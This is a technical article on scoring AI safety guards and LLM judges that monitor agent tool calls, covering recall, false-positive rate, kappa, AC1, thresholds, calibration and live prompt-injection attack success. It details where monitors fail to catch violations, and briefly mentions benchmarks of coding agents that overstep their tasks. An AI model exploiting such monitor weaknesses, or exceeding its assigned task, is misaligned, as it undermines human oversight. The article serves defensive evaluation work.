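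Their goal is to compare models, but a guard that blocks actions serves a different purpose. Judge A catches 16 more violations than Judge B and raises 64 more false alarms. For blocking, A is therefore better only if missing one violation is worse than raising four false alarms. That could easily be true for fraudulent payments and false for minor breaches of a style policy.

Every single score has such an exchange rate built into it. Starting from Judge B, it's possible to work out how many extra false alarms per extra violation caught would leave each score unchanged:

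| Score | False alarms that cancel out one extra violation caught |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 1 |
| F1 | 3.2 |
| Balanced accuracy | 11 |

Judge A's rate is four, so it loses on F1 and wins on balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy weights a missed violation against a false alarm by the ratio of safe items to violations, here 917 ÷ 83, so one missed violation counts as much as about 11 false alarms. The ratio would be 19 in the running example and 0.34 on HINTBench's main set, where one false alarm would count as much as about three missed violations. A guard's balanced accuracy may not depend on prevalence, but the relative weight of its two kinds of error does. That weight isn't based on how much harm each error causes.

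### Reporting recall and false-positive rate together

Evaluators should report recall and the false-positive rate together, with the counts used to calculate them. In the running example, recall is 80% (40 of 50) and the false-positive rate is 6% (57 of 950). Readers can calculate every other score in this section from those four counts, and can see that recall is based on only 50 violations.

Collot and colleagues object that two numbers may not show which judge is better, since one judge can have the better recall and the other the better false-positive rate. They are right, but a single score ranks the judges only through an unstated assumption about how serious a missed violation is compared with a false alarm.

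A single score can hide which kind of error a guard model makes. In Zheng and colleagues' results on a set of agent actions, AgentDoG caught 98.8% of the violations and wrongly flagged 73.5% of the safe actions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, caught 22.2% and wrongly flagged 1.1%. Their balanced accuracies are nearly equal, at 0.63 and 0.61, although AgentDoG would interrupt most actions and Qwen3-4B-Instruct would let most violations through. AgentDoG has the higher F1, 58.6 to 35.8, but F1 doesn't show which kind of error each model makes either.

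If one guard has both a higher recall and a lower false-positive rate, it is the better of the two on that set whatever the costs. Otherwise, the evaluator can calculate the price of the extra recall:

extra false alarms per extra violation caught = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [difference in false-positive rate ÷ difference in recall].

For Judges A and B, the formula gives 4 at 8.3% prevalence and about 36 at 1%. The prevalence in the formula should be the one expected where the guard will be used, which also determines the precision that users will see. Someone who knows roughly how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm can then choose between the judges, and anyone else knows what they still have to estimate.

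A paper that needs one number for a ranking can add balanced accuracy to the pair. If it uses F1, perhaps to match earlier work, it should specify which F1 and print the always-flag baseline beside it. If a guard flags nothing, its precision is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, and Jiang and colleagues' program records this as 0. If a test set has no safe items, the false-positive rate and balanced accuracy are undefined. Running the guard on safe runs of the same kind as well solves this.

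## Agreement corrected for chance: kappa and its rivals

Two annotators who labelled calls at random would still agree on some, and if both answered "safe" nearly every time, they would agree on nearly all. Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement expected from such guessing. Researchers designed these measures to compare raters, such as two doctors reading the same scans, but papers on guards and judges also use them to score a model's verdicts against reference labels.

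### Five measures on the same verdicts

Three of the measures have the same form:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

When one rater is a guard and the other is the set of reference labels, observed agreement is the guard's accuracy. In the running example, the labels mark 50 of the 1,000 calls as violations and the guard flags 97, including 40 of the 50, so observed agreement is 0.933. The three measures differ in how they define chance agreement.

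Cohen's kappa uses the agreement that would result if the guard flagged 9.7% of calls at random and the labels marked 5% at random:

chance agreement = 0.05 × 0.097 + 0.95 × 0.903 = 0.863

kappa = (0.933 − 0.863) ÷ (1 − 0.863) = 0.51.

Prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at 0.5, as though both sides used the two labels equally often. The formula then reduces to twice the accuracy minus one, which is 0.87 here.

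Gwet's AC1 starts from the idea that raters guess on only some items, that two guesses match half the time, and that guessing is more common when the labels are evenly split. If q is the average of the two violation rates, here 0.0735, then

chance agreement = 2q(1 − q) = 0.136

AC1 = (0.933 − 0.136) ÷ (1 − 0.136) = 0.92.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement and works for any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some items:

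alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement.

Expected disagreement is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the pool of all verdicts differ. For two raters, this is almost exactly 2q(1 − q), which is also the chance agreement in AC1. In the example, alpha is 0.51, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two lists of yes-or-no answers:

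MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] = 0.54.

All five equal 1 for perfect agreement. The next table adds a guard that never flags anything, which gets 950 of the 1,000 calls right.

| | Guard in the example | Guard that never flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations caught | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Kappa | 0.51 | 0 |
| Alpha | 0.51 | −0.03 |
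| MCC | 0.54 | undefined, usually set to 0 |
| AC1 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Adjusted kappa | 0.87 | 0.90 |

AC1 and adjusted kappa both rank the useless guard higher, yet researchers commonly recommend them when one label is rare. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), for example, reports both alongside kappa to reduce the influence of prevalence.

The reason becomes clear if kappa, adjusted kappa and AC1 are written like alpha, as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement.

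| | Guard in the example | Guard that never flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed disagreement | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| Expected disagreement, kappa | 0.137 | 0.050 |
| Expected disagreement, adjusted kappa | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Expected disagreement, AC1 | 0.864 | 0.951 |

When 5% of calls are violations, a guard that never flags disagrees with 5% of the labels. Kappa's chance disagreement for that guard is also 5%, so its kappa is 0. Adjusted kappa sets chance disagreement at 50% for every guard, so it always ranks guards in the same order as accuracy. AC1 sets it even higher when violations are rare, which brings its scores close to plain accuracy. A guard that flags everything is as uninformative as one that flags nothing. Kappa is 0 for both, but AC1 is −0.90 for the first and 0.95 for the second.

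### The prevalence paradox

Two raters can agree on nearly every item and still have a low kappa if one label is much more common than the other. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described this problem, known as the prevalence paradox or the kappa paradox, in *High agreement but low kappa*. AC1 and adjusted kappa are supposed to solve it. An agreement of 93.3% gives a kappa of 0.87 when both raters split the labels evenly, but 0.51 in the running example. *Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI*, a study of how consistently three raters read scans, responded to the paradox by reporting AC1 beside kappa. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) also argue for AC1 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*.

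A low kappa isn't necessarily misleading, though. Suppose the example guard's recall stays at 80% and its false-positive rate at 6% while violations become rarer.

| Violations per 1,000 calls | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Kappa | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| MCC | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| AC1 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Adjusted kappa | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

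AC1 also depends on prevalence, but it moves in the opposite direction from kappa. At 10 violations per 1,000 calls, seven out of eight flags are false alarms, which a kappa of 0.19 reflects much better than an AC1 of 0.93. But the kappa doesn't show that the guard still catches 80% of the violations.

### Why rarity can't make kappa negative

Kappa can also be written in terms of the four counts:

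kappa = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ ½[(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)].

MCC has the same numerator as kappa but divides it by the geometric mean of the two products in the square brackets, where kappa uses their arithmetic mean. MCC is therefore always at least as far from zero as kappa. Collot and colleagues give the formula for Youden's J, which divides the same numerator by (TP + FN)(FP + TN). In the running example, the numerator is 35,150 and the denominators are 68,650 for kappa, about 64,500 for MCC and 47,500 for J.

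None of the denominators can be negative, so all three measures have the sign of TP × TN − FP × FN. Like J, kappa is therefore negative only if the guard flags safe items at a higher rate than violations, which means it detected violations no better than chance on that sample. Rare violations can shrink a positive kappa towards zero but can't make it negative.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding agents that do more than they were asked to, uses a language model to judge some kinds of misbehaviour. Three annotators labelled 200 runs to check the model's judgements. On whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to its software environment, Gemini 3 Flash matched 92.5% of the labels, with a kappa of −0.01. On whether the agent had wasted computing resources, it matched 93.5%, with a kappa of −0.02. Do and colleagues attribute such values largely to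 the prevalence paradox and chose Gemini as their main judge.

If the published figures all come from the same 200 runs, they imply that Gemini caught none of the labelled violations involving environment changes. Gemini and the annotators agreed on 185 runs and disagreed on 15. Violations were rare, so nearly all the agreements were on safe runs. If Gemini had caught even one violation, TP × TN would be at least 184, while FP × FN can't exceed 56 because FP and FN add up to 15. Kappa would then be positive, which it wasn't. The same argument works for resource use, and the figures for the two other judges that Do and colleagues tested narrow down the number of labelled violations.

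| | Environment changes | Wasted resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled violations | 1 | 3 |
| Violations that Gemini caught | 0 | 0 |
| Safe runs that Gemini flagged | 14 of 199 | 10 of 197 |
| Labels that Gemini matched | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| Labels that a judge that never flags would match | 99.5% | 98.5% |

Rarity matters here because one violation, or even three, is far too few to measure recall. A judge that catches half of all violations would miss the single environment violation half the time, and all three resource violations one time in eight. If Gemini had caught the environment violation, its recall would have been 100% and its kappa 0.12. The paradox can explain a kappa that low despite perfect recall, but not one below zero.

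The annotators confirmed none of Gemini's 24 flags, so the sample provides no evidence that Gemini is a good judge of these two kinds of misbehaviour, though it doesn't prove that Gemini is a bad one. Switching to AC1 would hide this, since Gemini's AC1 on environment changes is 0.92. Labelling extra runs where the judge reports many violations would be more useful. Gemini flagged environment changes in 53% of one agent's runs on tasks that involved executing or testing code, and checking a few dozen of those flags would show whether they are right.

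### A low kappa that was deserved

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the company that provides an agent puts up a deposit, and users receive a payment from it if the agent breaks a stated promise. To test how well the system detects broken promises, Hua and colleagues had three language models label each run on ClawsBench, a benchmark of office tasks, and used the majority vote as the label.

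Two people then labelled 30 of the runs and settled their disagreements. Their final labels matched the committee's on 24 runs, with a kappa of 0.14. A footnote explains the low value by saying that the people found only five violations and that the committee found one of them. Those figures determine the whole table:

| | Committee: violation | Committee: safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People: violation | 1 | 4 |
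| People: safe | 2 | 23 |

The numerator of kappa is 1 × 23 − 2 × 4 = 15 and the denominator is 105, which gives the published 0.14.

Kappa is low because the committee missed four of the five violations. The small number of violations, which the footnote mentions, doesn't explain it, since kappa would have been 0.79 if the committee had caught all five and still raised two false alarms. The committee's raw agreement was also lower than that of a committee that called every run safe, which would have matched 25 of the 30 labels. The two people agreed on 27 of the same runs before they settled their disagreements, with a kappa of 0.52, so a much higher value was possible on this sample. The committee's AC1 is 0.74, which sounds respectable despite the missed violations.

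Five violations are too few to estimate the committee's recall precisely, but the result is still reason for caution about its labels, which Hua and colleagues use as ground truth when they score their system. In one run, the system flagged a violation that the two people had also found, but Hua and colleagues count it as a false alarm because the committee had called the run safe.

### Whether to correct for chance when there are labels

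Collot and colleagues argue that kappa and alpha are the wrong tools for choosing a judge. Agreement measures show how consistently two sources label the same items, whereas an evaluator wants to know how accurate the judge is. In their view, correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true answer is known. They also object that kappa can drop sharply when one class is rare, even if the judge handles that class well. The example guard supports the second objection, since its kappa fell from 0.74 to 0.19 while its error rates stayed the same.

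The first objection goes a little too far, because Youden's J, the basis of the balanced accuracy they recommend, also corrects for chance in a sense. It is 0 for any guard that flags at random, and it has the same numerator as kappa. The disagreement is about the denominator, which depends only on the labels for J but also on how often the guard flags for kappa.

This difference can change a ranking. Of the two judges that Collot and colleagues compare, Judge A has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49, but the lower kappa, 0.38 to 0.42. Their MCCs are nearly equal, at 0.427 and 0.423. Judge A flags 196 responses and Judge B flags 116, while only 83 are labelled as violations, and this mismatch lowers A's kappa more than B's. Delgado and Tibau found in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (2019) that on some unbalanced data a worse classifier gets a higher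 kappa, and that this doesn't happen with MCC.

Reference labels in most agent benchmarks are fallible, so scoring a guard against them compares it with another rater. This is an argument for using kappa, but kappa doesn't correct the wrong labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls with 20 wrong labels, a guard that judged every call correctly would have a kappa of 0.82.

Kappa can be used to compare a model with a human annotator. If two annotators reach a kappa of 0.52 with each other and a model reaches 0.14 with the labels they agreed on after discussion, the model is doing clearly worse than a person would. An accuracy of 80% on its own wouldn't show that. Both kappas must come from the same items, because kappa changes with prevalence. Even then the comparison is inexact, because labels that two people have discussed are probably better than either person's first attempt.

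Kappa and AC1 define chance agreement differently. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, argues that chance agreement between two raters should never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's estimate can come close to 1. The 0.5 limit is reasonable for two clinicians who examine every patient carefully. They agree that most patients don't have a rare disorder because most patients don't have it, yet kappa counts nearly all of that agreement as chance. The limit is a poor assumption for a guard under test, because the test should establish whether the guard distinguishes violations from safe calls at all.

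*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) summarises evidence for and against AC1. Konstantinidis, Le and Gao found in simulations that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 replaces kappa with a measure based on a different model rather than repairing it. Both points are compatible with the results above. AC1 is steadier partly because it hardly reacts to the rare class, which is the class a guard is supposed to find.

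Verbal grades make the confusion worse. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the usual ones, by Landis and Koch, who admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary. They call a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one above 0.80 "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that these grades don't apply to AC1. Applying them anyway would make the example guard "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. A guard that never flags would also be "almost perfect" by AC1.

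### Choosing a measure

Kappa is suitable for measuring agreement between two annotators, and alpha for three or more. AC1 can be reported alongside either but shouldn't replace it. Readers also need the number of items that at least one annotator called a violation, because the result may depend on very few of them.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, report an extreme case of high raw agreement with a low alpha. They asked language models to judge 300 chatbot answers in English and in five translations, then measured each model's consistency across the languages. On whether the chatbot had refused to answer, Command-A's verdicts matched 99.89% of the time, but its alpha was 0.00. Llama's verdicts matched slightly less often, at 99.78%, but its alpha was 0.67.

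Command-A's figures fit a single "yes" among 1,800 verdicts. Llama's fit two answers that it called refusals, one in five of the six languages and the other in only one. The difference between 0.00 and 0.67 therefore seems to depend on how the models judged two or three answers. Command-A wasn't erratic, but the sample contained almost no refusals, so the test couldn't show whether the model would recognise one consistently.

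If one annotator gives every item the same label, kappa is exactly 0 whatever the other annotator does. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses language models to study complaints about AI on social media, reports a kappa of 0 for this reason on some of its checks. It concludes from AC1 and raw agreement that its annotators were reliable. They may well have been, but an annotator who gives every item the same label hasn't shown that they would notice an exception.

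Negative values can be uninformative too. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used three models to judge whether a chatbot's answers were failures. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the answers, with kappas between −0.05 and −0.11. The paper describes 45 test cases, but the percentages fit 30, on which the judges passed one, three and three answers and no two judges passed the same one. Even if the two more lenient judges had passed answers at random, they would have shared only 0.3 passes on average. The sample was also limited to cases that ended in a confirmed failure, which tends to exclude answers that two judges would pass. Khandelwal is therefore right not to read these kappas as proof that the judges' verdicts are unrelated. Testing that would require a sample with more passes.

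For a benchmark with rare violations, this means giving annotators extra items that are likely to be violations, such as calls flagged by any of several guards. The extra items change the prevalence and therefore kappa, so the evaluator has to report how they were chosen.

Recall and the false-positive rate remain the main scores for comparing a guard's output with reference labels. MCC is a sensible addition when violations are about as common in the test set as they will be in deployment, because it falls when most flags are false alarms. Kappa is useful for comparison with the annotators' kappa on the same items. AC1 and adjusted kappa are unsuitable because a guard can score high on either without catching any violations.

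**Several guards together.** Alpha across the guards' verdicts shows how interchangeable the guards are, which helps decide whether a panel of three is worth the cost. It doesn't show whether the verdicts are correct, because it doesn't use the labels.

In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) measure agreement between models separately from accuracy. They had eight language models decide which research papers belonged in a literature review. The models agreed closely, with a mean AC1 of 0.83, but their average MCC against the reference decisions was only 0.365. The two numbers are on different scales, so the gap between them has no direct meaning, and a high AC1 is easy to reach when most papers get the same answer. Still, the models clearly agreed often enough that their agreement could have been mistaken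 for accuracy.

An evaluator considering a panel of guards should also count the labelled violations that every guard missed, because no voting rule can recover them.

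## Setting a threshold and predicting how the guard will do in use

The four counts describe a guard at one setting. If the guard returns a number, the evaluator can move the threshold, which changes the counts. At a higher threshold, the guard misses more violations but raises fewer false alarms. Whoever deploys the guard has to pick one threshold. They also need to know how many of its flags will be right in ordinary traffic and what the agent will do when a flag interrupts it.

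### From token probabilities to a score

Before a guard such as Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the two relevant logits into a score. If u is the logit for "unsafe" and s the logit for "safe",

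score = exp(u) ÷ [exp(u) + exp(s)].

Equal logits give a score of 0.5. If u is higher by 1, the score is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, the score is 0.95. Choosing the more likely of the two words is the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

A threshold of 0.5 is not necessarily the best choice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guards on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, varied the threshold for several models and found that F1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 peaked at around 0.1. The threshold made little difference to Gemma 3 27B, a prompted general-purpose model, which over-flagged at every setting.

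### What the curves show

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen safe item, with ties counting half. AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. Prevalence affects neither rate, so it doesn't affect the curve.

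A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at each threshold, and it depends on prevalence. Random scores give an area under the curve (AUPRC) roughly equal to the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.60 is poor on a balanced set but impressive on one where 1% of items are violations.

Both areas measure how well the scores rank items, and a guard can rank well but have a bad threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest ShieldGemma had an AUPRC of 90.9 out of 100 on SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot answers, but an F1 of 26.2 at a threshold of 0.5.

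The areas also average over thresholds that nobody would use, such as those with a false-positive rate of 60%. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids this by measuring the share of violations the guard catches when it may flag, say, at most 1% of safe items. Results in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a check on agents' tool calls, show how much the two kinds of measure can differ. The test set has 1,000 synthetic traces, half of them violations.

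| Model running the check | ROC AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Precision at 80% recall | Precision at 90% recall | Precision at 95% recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.9997 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 0.9930 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.9431 | 0.000 | 0.982 | 0.845 | 0.695 |

GPT-4.1 nano has an AUC of 0.943 but catches no violations at a false-positive rate of 1%, which allows five false alarms among the 500 safe traces. Its precision of 0.982 at 80% recall implies seven or eight false alarms, or a rate of about 1.5%. The check returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and language models tend to reuse a few round values for such scores. Nano probably gave its highest value to more than five safe traces along with many violations. If so, even the strictest threshold that flags anything exceeds the 1% limit.

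The zero therefore reflects a coarse score, and someone who could accept a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would catch at least 80% of the violations. Higher recall brings more false alarms. The published precision implies about 83 at 90% recall and 208 at 95%.

Coarse scores can also cause errors in the evaluator's own program. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined 21 simple classifiers for agent safety whose published error rates came from linear interpolation between thresholds on the ROC curve. One classifier had a published false-positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, but counting the flagged safe items gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%. Evaluators should always count errors at the actual threshold.

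### Guards that return only a word

If the guard's weights are public, the evaluator can usually read the token probabilities even though the guard normally outputs a word. This works less well for a guard like TS-Guard, which writes an analysis before its rating, because the analysis has often already determined the rating and the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The evaluator can instead run the guard several times with some randomness and use the share of "unsafe" answers as the score, but this takes several times as much compute.

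A guard with a middle rating can be scored at two thresholds without extra work, by either counting that rating as a violation or not. On AgentDojo, TS-Guard has 89.5% recall with 7.4% false positives when the middle rating counts as a violation (strict), and 52.8% recall with 0.8% false positives when it doesn't (loose). *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) gets several settings in a similar way, by changing how severe a finding has to be before a code auditor blocks anything.

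The same paper notes that choosing randomly between two rules could give a false-positive rate and recall between theirs. For TS-Guard, using the stricter reading 64% of the time and the looser one otherwise would give, on average, a false-positive rate of 5% and a recall of about 76%. This helps when comparing guards at the same false-positive rate, but it's an odd way to run a guard, since the same call might pass one time and fail the next.

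Without access to probabilities, a middle rating or repeated runs, the evaluator has only one point on the ROC curve and should report the recall and false-positive rate at that point. Standard software will still compute an "AUC" from yes-or-no verdicts, but the result equals balanced accuracy.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Suppose a missed violation costs M and a false alarm costs A. If an item has probability q of being a violation, passing it costs qM on average and flagging it costs (1 − q)A. Flagging is cheaper when

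q > A ÷ (A + M).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the guard should flag anything with more than a 1 in 21 (about 4.8%) chance of being a violation.

That rule needs true probabilities, which guards rarely provide. The evaluator can instead calculate the total loss at each threshold from recall, the false-positive rate and the prevalence expected in use. The guard in the running example might have the following settings. Losses are per 1,000 calls, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20.

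| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Cost at 5% prevalence | Cost at 1% | Cost at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 92% | 20% | 270 | 214 | 201 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 6% | 257 | 99 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 1% | 410 | 90 | 18 |
| Never flag | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |

The best threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as violations become rarer. At 0.1% prevalence, using the guard at its best threshold is barely cheaper than having no guard, even before counting the cost of running it.

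Many teams can't estimate either cost, so they limit the false-positive rate instead. *Gate AI* (2026) picks the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a false-positive rate of at most 1%, because people reportedly start ignoring or bypassing a detector above roughly that rate. A limit is easier to agree on than a cost ratio, but it still implies one. In the table above, a 1% limit selects the 0.9 threshold even at 5% prevalence, where its cost is 60% higher than that of the 0.5 threshold.

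### Setting the threshold on separate data

Choosing the threshold on the test set makes the guard's score too high, because the threshold is partly fitted to chance features of that set. The evaluator should choose the threshold on one set of runs, fix it, and then score the guard on another.

Published comparisons don't always do this. For guards with a middle rating, Zheng and colleagues tried both ways of counting it on the test data and reported the better result. This slightly inflated the scores of StepGuard's competitors, so it doesn't undermine the paper's main claim.

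Even a properly chosen threshold may perform differently on new data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read an agent's internal activations. On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to produce false alarms in 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% to 20.0% of the test cases. A threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate caught none of the 38 cases that contained a violation, although the monitor's AUC was 0.922.

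Part of that gap arises because the AUC compares single attempts, while each of Gao's cases consists of ten attempts and counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags any safe one. For a guard that checks every call but has a limit on interrupted runs, the evaluator should take the highest score from each safe run and use those scores to set the threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) likewise defines false-alarm risk as the chance that any step of a safe sequence triggers an alarm.

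Strict limits need a lot of safe runs. The most cautious threshold that the data can support is the highest score among the safe runs. For 95% confidence that no more than a share α of new safe runs will exceed it, Gao gives the minimum number of independent safe runs, m, as

m ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − α).

The minimum is 29 independent safe cases for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. One of Gao's experiments had only 23, so the procedure did not set a threshold. Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee that the guard will catch any violations.

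The safe runs should also resemble those the guard will check in use. *Gate AI* applies one threshold to every dataset, then works out which threshold each dataset would have needed for the same false-positive rate. If those thresholds are far apart, a single threshold will raise too many false alarms on some datasets and miss too many violations on others.

### Calibration

A guard is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are violations. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the guard's average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin. If a guard is 95% confident about each of the 100 verdicts in a bin and 80 are right, that bin has a gap of 15 percentage points.

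Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 datasets and found that they were generally overconfident. On one set of prompts, most of the confidence values for Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were between 90% and 100%. On prompts written to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%.

Those guards date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones have the same problem. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. Their figures are averages over several datasets, multiplied by 100.

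| Guard | AUPRC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 82.8 | 13.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 84.8 | 10.9 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 84.9 | 8.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 78.1 | 9.5 |

Qwen3Guard ranks items best but has the worst calibration of the four. It may still be a reasonable choice for someone who will tune a threshold on their own data, but not for someone who needs to read the score as a probability. Both studies used chatbot text, so they are only indirect evidence of how well guards score agents' actions.

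Temperature scaling, a common fix for miscalibrated scores, divides the logits by a constant chosen on labelled data. This pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5 but keeps all the scores in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change.

Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose a guard's scores are calibrated on a balanced benchmark, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a call is a violation. Where only 1% of calls are violations, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the guard should flag scores above about 0.83 at that prevalence, compared with 0.05 on the balanced benchmark.

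### Precision where violations are rare

Low prevalence also lowers precision, as the running example showed. If that guard's recall of 0.80 and false-positive rate of 0.06 hold in use, 100,000 calls would produce:

| Prevalence | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4,000 | 5,700 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 800 | 5,940 | 0.12 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 5,994 | 0.013 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the calls are safe in every row. At 0.1% prevalence, a reviewer would read about 76 flags to find one violation. For half the flags to be right, the guard could wrongly flag at most about one safe call in 1,250. A benchmark with 500 safe items can't establish a rate that low, because a guard that good would usually raise no false alarms on it.

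Even much better guards can raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. In OpenAI's test, GPT-4.1 mini caught 98.6% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate. With the same rates, about 9% of its flags would be correct if 0.1% of the cases it checked were violations.

These predictions assume that the guard's error rates will be the same in use as on the benchmark, which may not be true. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) checked such a prediction for a classifier that finds flaws in files that automate software builds. Based on the benchmark's error rates, precision should have been 77.9% on older files where 31.5% of items had the flaw. Actual precision was 71.7%, because the false-positive rate rose from 9.5% to 14.9%.

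The best remedy is to measure the rates on ordinary traffic. For example, OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* computes AUC and precision at set levels of recall on a user's own labelled data. Once the guard is running, reading a random sample of its flags gives its precision without an estimate of prevalence. Measuring recall also requires reading some of the calls that the guard passed.

### From recorded runs to live agents

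Mou and colleagues tested TS-Guard on live agents. GPT-4o completed 20.8% of user tasks when a flag ended the run and 42.8% when the agent received the guard's analysis instead. Attacks succeeded at similar rates either way. With Qwen2.5-14B as the agent, the gap in task completion was much smaller, at 36.5% and 42.7%.

Recorded scores might still predict which guard does best if the response to a flag stays the same. Mou and colleagues put three guards into TS-Flow, the arrangement with feedback. The recorded figures below are calculated from their results on saved AgentDojo calls. Without a guard, 56.2% of attacks succeeded, so a simple prediction of the success rate with a guard is 56.2% multiplied by the share of violations it misses.

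| Guard | Violations caught, recorded | Safe calls flagged, recorded | Attack success, predicted | Attack success, live | User tasks completed, live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TS-Guard | 89.5% | 7.4% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 97.2% | 53.8% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 24.9% |
| Safiron | 56.3% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 7.7% | 22.4% |

The recorded scores are a fair guide to how the guards do in use. Safiron misses the most violations and lets the most attacks through. ShieldAgent-THU raises many false alarms, and the agent completes few of its tasks with it. But the prediction is too pessimistic for TS-Guard and Safiron, possibly because an attack that needs several calls gives the guard several chances to stop it. The agent also completes slightly fewer tasks with Safiron than with ShieldAgent-THU, even though Safiron raises fewer than half as many false alarms.

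Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test with a newer agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The figures are approximate because they come from rounded accuracy and F1 scores.

| Guard | Violations caught, recorded | Safe calls flagged, recorded | Attack success, live | User tasks completed, live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 25.1% | 89.7% |
| StepGuard | 99% | 6% | 1.2% | 90.7% |
| TS-Guard | 73% | 1% | 6.2% | 92.8% |
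| Qwen3-4B with a prompt | 62% | 3% | 12.3% | 93.0% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 95% | 47% | 18.1% | 85.3% |

StepGuard did very well both on the recorded calls and with the live agent. Surprisingly, ShieldAgent-THU did well only on the recorded calls. It caught about 95% of the recorded violations, so the simple prediction for its live attack success rate was 1.2%, but the actual rate was about 15 times higher. It stopped fewer live attacks than Qwen3-4B, which had missed more than a third of the recorded violations.

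With the same guard, only 1.4% of attacks had succeeded in the test by Mou and colleagues. The two tests used different agents and gave them different feedback, so it isn't clear what caused the change. Zheng and colleagues replaced a blocked call with a message telling the agent to reconsider, without the guard's reasoning. Mou and colleagues have some evidence that the content of the feedback matters. On another set of injection attacks, with Qwen2.5-14B as the agent, 7.0% succeeded when the agent received TS-Guard's full output and 26.0% when it received only the rating.

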